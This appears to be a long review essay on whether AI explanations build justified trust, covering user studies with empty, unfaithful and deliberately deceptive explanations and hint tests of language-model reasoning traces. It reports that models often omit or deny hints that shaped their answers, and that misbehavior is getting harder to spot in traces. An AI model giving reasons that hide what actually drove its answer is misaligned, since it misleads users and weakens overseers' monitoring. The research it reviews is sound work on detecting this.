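In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) ask when an explanation ought to make someone trust a system more. They take trust to mean relying on something with little or no monitoring. An explanation fosters the right kind of trust if it gives the user good reason to believe the system is reliable and that belief leads her to check it less.

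Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations usually justify trust in a system. Developers can measure reliability without explanations by testing the system on cases with known answers, and explaining a verdict doesn't make the software more accurate. If trusting a system means monitoring it less, a doctor who studies explanations to catch mistakes is doing the opposite. Explanations can help developers find and fix faults, but tests still have to show whether the fix worked. Ferrario and Loi conclude that it is unjustified to consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

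One more case should barely change a user's estimate of how accurate a well-tested system is. Suppose a hospital has tried a skin classifier on 1,000 photographs and it was right on 850, or 85%. If a biopsy confirms the next verdict a dermatologist sees, the record becomes 851 out of 1,001, or 85.01%. If the biopsy contradicts it, the record becomes 84.92%. A sensible red border is weaker evidence than a biopsy that the verdict is right, so it should change her estimate even less. If she had no test results, only a vague expectation of 85% with the weight of ten photographs, one mistake would lower her estimate to 8.5 ÷ 11, or 77%. Users who don't know the measured error rate therefore have more reason to learn from single cases.

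An explanation can still give a user reason to accept or reject a particular verdict. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier, then sees from a map that the pixels it relied on lie far from the lesion. She follows her own judgement. The explanation doesn't make the classifier more reliable, but it may make the dermatologist and classifier more reliable together, and the patient has to trust the pair. Ferrario and Loi accept that whether explanations do improve the pair is an empirical question, and the experiments on acceptance gave mixed results. The map could also be wrong about which pixels the classifier used.

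The argument from testing is weaker when the test doesn't resemble the cases the system will be used on. Suppose the classifier is going to a clinic that never puts rulers in its photographs. A classifier that relies on the lesion and one that relies on rulers would both score 85% in the hospital's test. In the clinic, the first would still be right 85% of the time, but the second only 65%. The dermatologist initially thinks there is a 10% chance that hers relies on rulers. A map highlights the ruler for half of the verdicts from a ruler-reliant classifier, and mistakenly does so for 5% of the verdicts from the other kind. All these numbers are invented. The table shows what she should conclude from one map of a hospital photograph with a ruler in it.

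| What the map highlights | Chance that the classifier relies on rulers | Expected accuracy in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen no map | 10% | 83% |
| The border only | 6% | 84% |
| The ruler | 53% | 74% |

One map highlighting the ruler should lower her estimate by about 9 points, while one highlighting the border should raise it by only about 1. She already expected the classifier to use the lesion, so she learns little from a map suggesting that it does. The students in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry, and their lower estimates might have been reasonable if they had been asked about pictures with different backgrounds. For more photographs like those in the hospital's test, her estimate should stay at 85% whatever the map shows, because both kinds of classifier scored 85% there. Once the clinic has tested the classifier on enough of its own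 photographs, it can use that result too.

If the developers had blanked out the corner where the ruler lies, the map would look the same for both kinds of classifier, and her estimate for the clinic should stay at 83%.

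## Experiments with empty, wrong and deceptive explanations

If a model relies on a ruler in a skin photo, a saliency map with that corner blanked out misleads the dermatologist without looking wrong. To test whether people notice such faults, researchers show some participants deliberately faulty explanations and compare their reactions with those of people who see sound explanations or none.

An explanation can be wrong about the model or about the world. The red border is right about the mole but wrong about the classifier. A caption saying that smooth borders are a sign of melanoma would be wrong about moles, even if the classifier did follow that rule. The dermatologist would reject the caption at once because she knows about moles, but she would have to know something about the classifier to see what is wrong with the red border.

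### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason. When the favour was larger, the quality of the reason mattered.

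Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten people saw real explanations, ten saw none, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The app recommended a salad for lunch. The table shows how many people in each group reacted in each way.

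| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT. The empty explanations also had some content. One told people that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives a poor reason but also promises the best result, which the four people who chose the salad said they wanted for the mother. The researchers could have separated the effects of the promise and the reason by giving another group the promise alone.

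Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Truss and colleagues could have used empty text to check whether the content of their chart descriptions mattered.

Explanations can also be detailed but have no basis. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old songs had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw predictions from a fictional AI that was right half the time, and they could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random.

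People switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it contradicted their own, whether or not they were shown reasons. Ignoring the AI was sensible, since people were right 63% to 70% of the time by themselves. Among those who filled in a trust questionnaire, the 15 who had seen reasons reported slightly more trust than the 16 who had not, but none of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant.

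Participants knew that the AI had received only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and a few even listed musical features among the things the AI had considered. One person did notice that different explanations contradicted each other. Others may have spotted problems without mentioning them, because nobody had asked them to look for any.

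Baseless explanations may be more persuasive to people who have no opinion of their own. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task in which they could hardly tell whether its predictions were right. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions.

### Explanations that don't match the model

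In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both the accuracy of the model and the faithfulness of its explanations. Their 286 participants decided whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then decided again after seeing a classifier's verdicts. One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, only 3%.

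Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. In the faithful version, these were the words that had influenced the classifier most. The researchers checked this by giving the classifier only those four words, and it repeated its original verdict at least 97% of the time. In the unfaithful version, a program picked the words at random. The table shows average trust scores from a questionnaire.

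| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust the most. Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, while faithful ones did not. Both kinds lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier equally, so those ratings don't show that people could tell the two kinds apart. Neither kind changed people's low opinion of the worst classifier, whose mistakes were obvious.

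People's behavior differed from what they reported. When the 97% accurate classifier was wrong, people who had judged the tweet correctly switched to the wrong verdict 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Each person saw only about one such mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues caution that this measure gave ambiguous results. Still, the results suggest that a faithful explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

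Random highlights also look odd, since they can easily fall on words unrelated to offence. Users may therefore have trusted the 76% classifier less because the highlights looked odd rather than because they were unfaithful to the model. Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test explanations that look meaningful but don't match the model.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) followed up the experiment with cats and dogs in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, using a working system that answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected there. One group saw these explanations, and another saw explanations that belonged to different questions. A third group saw only the system's answers, and a fourth worked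 without the system. The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly.

Compared with people who saw only the answers, those with the proper explanations worked faster and made fewer errors. Those with mismatched explanations also worked faster, but they made more errors and agreed with the system less, even though it was usually right. They also found their explanations less helpful than the group with proper explanations did.

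Nourani and colleagues conclude that the mismatched explanations made people distrust the system. The explanations may instead have sent people to the wrong part of the video. Someone who jumps to a marked section and sees no orange may answer "no" without having any opinion of the system. Showing the mismatched list of objects without the marked sections could help distinguish the two accounts.

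The mismatched explanations in the video experiment did not significantly change people's estimates of the system's accuracy, whereas senseless boxes on pictures of cats and dogs had lowered students' estimates in the earlier experiment. Being able to count the system's mistakes does not seem to explain the difference. People in the video experiment could keep a rough count because they saw the correct answer after every question, and the students could also keep one.

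Seeing the correct answer can also keep users from noticing that an explanation is faulty. Suppose a trainee dermatologist sees the verdict "malignant" with a harmless feature of the mole highlighted. If a biopsy then confirms the verdict, it will seem to confirm the explanation as well, and she may look for the same feature in her next patient.

Language models can produce unfaithful reasons that read as well as faithful ones. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had models suggest headlines for news articles. Some responses gave no reason, some gave a reason, and some gave a false reason that the researchers had told the model to make up. Ninety-nine people imagined they were reporters and rated the responses one at a time, then ranked groups of them by how trustworthy they seemed.

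When people saw the responses one at a time, their trust ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those with false reasons below those with ordinary reasons. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so the ratings of single responses are probably closer to everyday use.

The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness. Participants knew nothing about how the model had chosen a headline, so they could only compare how good the reasons sounded, and a model told to invent a false reason may have written a worse one. Sharma and colleagues also assumed without checking that the ordinary reasons were faithful, but some of those may have been as unrelated to the model's choice as the invented ones.

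### Explanations that support a bad verdict

In other experiments, the explanation supports a verdict that is wrong or that serves somebody else's interests. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed people film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the supporting words highlighted. For some reviews, they reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the new label. This is often possible because reviews mix praise and criticism. One reviewer, for example, enjoyed an old gangster film but complained that one actor was "grossly miscast".

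The 140 people whose answers the researchers kept rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. Their average was 3.74 for the classifier's own labels and 3.58 for reversed ones. The classifier labeled about 87% of reviews correctly, so most of the reversed labels must have been wrong. Given that, the difference in agreement was very small, though statistically significant.

People could have found out by reading the review, so many of them probably didn't read it closely. The researchers had already removed 60 of the original 200 participants for answering too quickly or giving the same answer every time. Nobody saw labels without highlights, so the experiment can't show how much of the agreement was due to the explanations.

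Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, imagined a shop owner who pays for an AI system to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed the travel time for every option. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and people could change their minds. Four agents used different styles of explanation:

- The exhaustive agent wrote at length about general matters such as traffic signals and topography. Everything it wrote was true.
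- The contrastive agent compared its route only with slower ones.
- The statistical agent discussed formulas for working out travel time.
- The sociable agent flattered the user's taste.

The exhaustive and contrastive agents each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the statistical agent and 18% for the sociable agent. Of the 50 people, 44 changed their route at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% picked the exhaustive one and 38% the contrastive one.

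The contrastive agent's explanation misleads by implication. A driver who reads that the red route is faster than the blue one may assume that red is the fastest, because the agent would otherwise have mentioned a faster route. She could have checked this against the times on the map. Drivers who followed the exhaustive agent may have had a better excuse, because they could reasonably think that software that mentioned traffic signals had information the times did not reflect.

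For comparison, another agent made equally bad recommendations but showed only a plain table that ranked the routes by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. Masters and colleagues take this as support for their advice to present information in a standard format and let users compare the options. However, the table also made it obvious that the recommended route was slower, so the result doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from the explanations. A recommendation with neither a table nor an explanation would be a better baseline.

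*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

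Wrong verdicts given with a reason raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts given alone. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people.

The difference between the effects of deceptive and honest explanations may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point when the AI correctly calls it false, but up by three when the AI calls it true. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, because both groups had the same room to change their ratings.

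Explanations were less persuasive when the reason did not support the conclusion, which suggests that people notice some bad arguments. Danry and colleagues measured this support by having GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to think that each claim supported the verdict. The measure is called "logical validity", but it is close to a measure of plausibility.

False facts are harder to catch than weak arguments, even for people who are looking for them. A professional fact-checker instructed the researchers, who then each checked the explanations independently. Yet one of their examples treats as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, and treats as deceptive a reply that it is bright orange, which is the actual colour of flight recorders. This was a trivia item, so it does not affect the results for headlines.

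### Deliberate deception and honest accidents

Explanations can give users false beliefs even if nobody meant to deceive them. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, distinguish pitfalls, which are unexpected harmful effects of explanations added in good faith, from dark patterns, which are designed to trick users. Anyone who discovers a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by producing the same effect deliberately.

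Their example comes from an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots acted identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in words, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, a learning program's estimates of how good each available action is. The researchers included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to impress participants.

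Participants with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers anyway. Those with one associated mathematics with intelligence and thought they might be able to use the numbers later to correct the robot. Those without one took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was clever. The numbers were genuine and the fault lay in what people inferred from them, so a faithful explanation can also be a pitfall.

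*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) adds a grey area between accident and intent, in which people know the limits of an explanation method and ignore or exploit them. A dermatologist would see the same red border whether a skin classifier's developers did not know that its maps often miss rulers, knew but released the product anyway because customers like the maps, or blanked out the corners to conceal the problem.

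A user can't tell from an explanation alone what its developers intended, but a regulator could learn something from records of what they knew. Whether the developers meant to mislead also matters for prevention. According to Ehsan and Riedl, pitfalls are discovered only when people use the explanations, so testing with users can help well-meaning developers find them. A dishonest developer could use the same tests to learn which explanations mislead people best.

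### What people can detect

People often notice when an explanation is implausible, but they rarely notice that it is unfaithful unless they have other evidence. The clearest evidence that they notice implausibility comes from the random highlights on the 76% classifier, the mismatched video explanations and the weak arguments about headlines. In each case, the fault was visible in the explanation or in the material beside it.

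However, people also missed faults that they could have seen. The diet app's empty reasons seemed to satisfy most of those who read them, and drivers accepted routes that the map showed to be slower. The Eurovision participants knew what information the AI had received, which was evidence that its explanations were unfaithful, but such evidence is not enough if people have no reason to compare it with the explanation.

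The second half of the conclusion has less direct support. The ideal experiment would compare two equally plausible explanations, one verified as faithful and the other as unfaithful. None of these experiments made that comparison, although Spillner and colleagues planned one that would. Sharma and colleagues came closest, but did not check whether the ordinary reasons were faithful. The main argument is that if two explanations look equally good, a user who sees only one has no basis for suspicion.

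Schneider and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations. Someone who doesn't know what cats and dogs are can't detect the deception, however many examples she sees, because an honest system trained on swapped labels would behave exactly the same way.

They also prove that users can detect some omissions without looking inside the model. If two inputs differ in only one feature and receive different verdicts, that feature must have affected the verdict, and an explanation that gives it no weight is incomplete. The dermatologist could photograph the same mole with and without the ruler, keeping everything else the same. If the verdict changed but neither map highlighted the ruler, she would know the maps were incomplete. If the verdict stayed the same, the ruler might still have affected the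 score without pushing it across the threshold.

Schneider and colleagues also trained software to recognise altered verdicts and explanations. It was more than 90% accurate when the alterations were large, but rarely exceeded 60% when they were slight, compared with 50% for guessing. The software learned from examples labelled as honest or deceptive, which ordinary users don't have. The researchers recommend that the law give auditors access to the model so they can compare its explanations with what it does.

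## Tests of whether explanations match the model

The dermatologist could test her maps by photographing the mole with and without the ruler, and researchers test language models similarly. They cannot read a model's reasons directly, so they change the question, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation. In some tests, they plant a cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. In others, they measure whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answer.

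### Planting a hint

A typical hint test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave models cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the correct answers to sample questions. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

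In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases where models denied seeing any hint, although it had demonstrably affected their answers.

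Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, which were leading open models in early 2026. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests as possible reasons that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that he defined acknowledgment more broadly. His data show how much the definition matters, because he graded the same cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint, and separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

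| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

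The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. When a trace mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds, a phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, while a stricter judge may not. A rise from 39% in one study to 75% in another is therefore weak evidence that models have become more candid.

Chance can also lower the scores. If a model changes its answer to a four-option question for an unrelated reason, it will choose the hinted option about one time in three, and the test will count its trace as hiding a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions and keeping only those the model had answered correctly without the hint.

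Most of these scores describe the trace, but the user may see only the answer. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, both the trace and the answer did in 32.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The answer therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Since keywords can appear without any admission of influence, the real gap in candour could be larger or smaller.

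In ordinary use, the hint may be the user's own opinion. If a dermatologist writes that she suspects melanoma and asks a chatbot to assess the mole, the chatbot may agree partly because of her remark but give only medical reasons. She would then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that misbehavior is harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

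### When the explanation leaves the hint out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to omit something. On this view, a trace that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps that affected the answer.

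One research team ran a hint test on three fairly small models and found, as earlier researchers had, that at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the hint. The team then replaced each of those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, which suggests that the traces had influenced at least some of the answers.

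Another experiment separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, the researchers added the hint to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but supplied the trace the model had written with the hint present. With the professor hint, this second trace made the hinted answer more probable for every model and task, even though it did not mention the professor. The hint had evidently changed the reasoning in the trace, which then affected the answer.

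Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor was close to 90%. They take the rise with more traces as a sign that many single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But any occasional behavior becomes likely over enough attempts. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. They reply that random mentions should have produced similar growth for all kinds of hint, whereas the curves for two other hints stayed nearly flat in the small models. This reply is not decisive, because a mention rate close to zero would also produce a flat curve.

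The experiment with two routes is stronger evidence, and it shows that a trace can influence the answer even when it omits the hint. But such a trace can still mislead users. The red border is a real cause of the verdict, and it misleads the dermatologist. A trace that turns a professor's opinion into several independent-looking arguments could mislead her in the same way. She also normally sees only one trace, so it doesn't help her that the model might have mentioned the professor in another.

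### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to hint tests for a different reason. The tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer, which the researchers expect to happen less often as models improve. It was not yet rare in Young's experiment, where hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, and Qwen3.5-27B was the most susceptible. A test that doesn't depend on changing the model's answer with a hint would still be useful.

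Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, which in their experiments is another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

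NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.33. The explanation has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same score, because only 10 points of improvement were possible. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

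Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five models acted as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. The test used 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, and the questions in each pair differed in at most two features. For example, one question might ask whether a patient has heart disease, and the other might ask the same about a patient who is older but otherwise identical. For most of the datasets, the researchers paired existing entries instead of inventing the changes, because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.

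Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. It was 34.7% for GPT-5.2, where average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

Even a perfect explanation would have scored below 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues put the maximum at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and at 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

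Average NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

To test whether models' explanations of their own answers contain information that other models lack, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. Self-explanations scored higher on NSG for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. The advantage also appeared for Gemma 3, whose models do not generate reasoning traces before they answer, so access to a trace can't fully explain it.

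These differences are statistically clear, but the outside explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply from the question and the answer, and only the remaining 5% to 12% is evidence of self-knowledge. The explanations may have helped because different models weigh similar considerations, or because any sensible list of reasons makes the predictor more accurate.

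Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15% across models. It was highest among the smallest models and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

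Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 to continue straight both times. Random variation could explain a single pair of answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes a coincidence less likely. This case is not typical of the misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they saw came from difficulty describing how the model used relevant information, rather than from attempts to hide bias.

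### Correct predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's verdicts without naming their true cause. Suppose a skin classifier labels a mole "malignant" if there is a ruler beside it and "benign" otherwise, but its explanations cite ragged borders. In the hospital's photographs, 90% of moles with ragged borders have a ruler beside them, and so do 10% of moles with smooth borders. An observer who believes the explanation will predict "malignant" for every ragged border and "benign" for every smooth one, and she will be right 90% of the time. If she would have been right 70% of the time without it, the NSG is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67, which is well above any model's overall score in the experiment.

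The error would show up in photographs where the border and the ruler don't go together. Mayne and colleagues' pairs can catch some errors of this kind, because the two members of a pair differ in at most two features, and sometimes only in the real cause. But most of their questions come from existing datasets, where features are often correlated, so an explanation that cites a correlate of the real cause can still earn some credit.

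A faithful explanation can also score too low. If an observer already knows that a classifier responds to borders, she learns nothing new from an accurate map of the border, and the NSG is zero. The score therefore measures how much a particular observer learned about particular cases. It can support a claim that the explanation is faithful, but directly testing whether a feature caused the output requires changing that feature and leaving everything else alone.

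Another experiment shows how much of the explanations' predictive value may come from information about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three fairly small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A language model then used different kinds of explanation to predict the three models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

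| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence with the most influence on the answer | 10 to 17 points |
| The model's explanation after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The word or phrase with the most influence on the answer | −1 to 1 point |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of what it conveyed was not specific to the model that wrote it. One model's reasoning raised correct predictions by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning noted that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, so the predictor could tell that the model would find no answer to a question about when the office was founded. Almost any competent reader of the passage would have reached the same conclusion.

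Fluent wording did not make up for missing information. When another language model rewrote the attribution results as smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points, compared with at least 10 for a plain template that quoted the influential sentence. People often find fluent explanations convincing, so an explanation can easily seem plausible but have little predictive value.

### Machines and people as predictors

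Researchers use language models as predictors because human participants are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, uses a machine predictor's score to approximate how useful an explanation would be to people. But a machine predictor may behave differently from a person, and it may not need the explanation to make its prediction.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers on test items chosen so that the classifier was right on half. A predictor that solved every item correctly would therefore have matched the classifier 50% of the time. In several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names matched it more than 70% of the time, so they must have reproduced many of its mistakes. Explanations improved the predictions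 little, except when categories such as anger and annoyance were hard to distinguish.

Hiding the category names created another problem, because the best "explanation" then only revealed which category each anonymous label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Clearer instructions did not solve the first problem either. When Poché and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the classifier, the scores generally fell. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses NSG, similarly tells its predictor to predict the other system's behavior and not to answer the question itself.

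This criticism applies less to NSG than to raw accuracy, because NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without the explanation. The result still depends on the predictor. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by only about 5 points for the two stronger ones. Their formula gives an NSG of about 33% to 36% for the weaker predictors and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones. Without explanations, all five tended to predict that the answer would change when it did not. One made this mistake in 29.9% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 14.5% when given the explanation. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a bias that people may not have.

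In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior*, Hong and Roth started with yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, then wrote follow-up questions based on Grice's maxims. A follow-up might replace "all" in "Do all birds fly?" with "some", replace a word with a closely related one, supply a missing fact or change an assumption. For comparison, three language models also wrote follow-ups.

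The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of follow-up, so the net gain was 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose most on follow-ups that supplied a missing fact, from 76% to 82%, and fell from 56% to 54% on those written by GPT-3.5. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

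Machine predictors gained far more on the full set of questions, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. They could also decline to guess, so part of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. The machines were a poor substitute for people in this experiment, because on the questions both had judged, the machine's yes-or-no prediction matched the human one about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers.

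Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so unevenly. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out what GPT-4 would answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, participants had to guess.

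Other explanations drew attention to a detail that did not determine the answer. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. In cases like this, people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation.

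## Interviews and workshops with the people who use explanations

Acceptance rates can show that an explanation changed a decision, but not what the user took it to mean. To find that out, researchers interview people, read their comments or watch them work. These studies are usually small, and many take place outside the workplace. Of the people in this section, only a few Swedish surgeons and employment caseworkers were dealing with systems from their own jobs.

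### Checking claims with the evidence at hand

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers played the part of fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. A language model gave a verdict of true or false on each claim, with its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong on four. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two short excerpts from the articles the model had used.

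One group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. Another saw reasons for the verdict. For the windmill claim, which the model correctly called false, the reasons quoted an article saying that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A third group saw reasons for the model's certainty, and these reasons were harder to follow. One was that the words "expended to" in the article matched "invested in building" in the claim, which made the model less certain that the claim was false. A participant in this group called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

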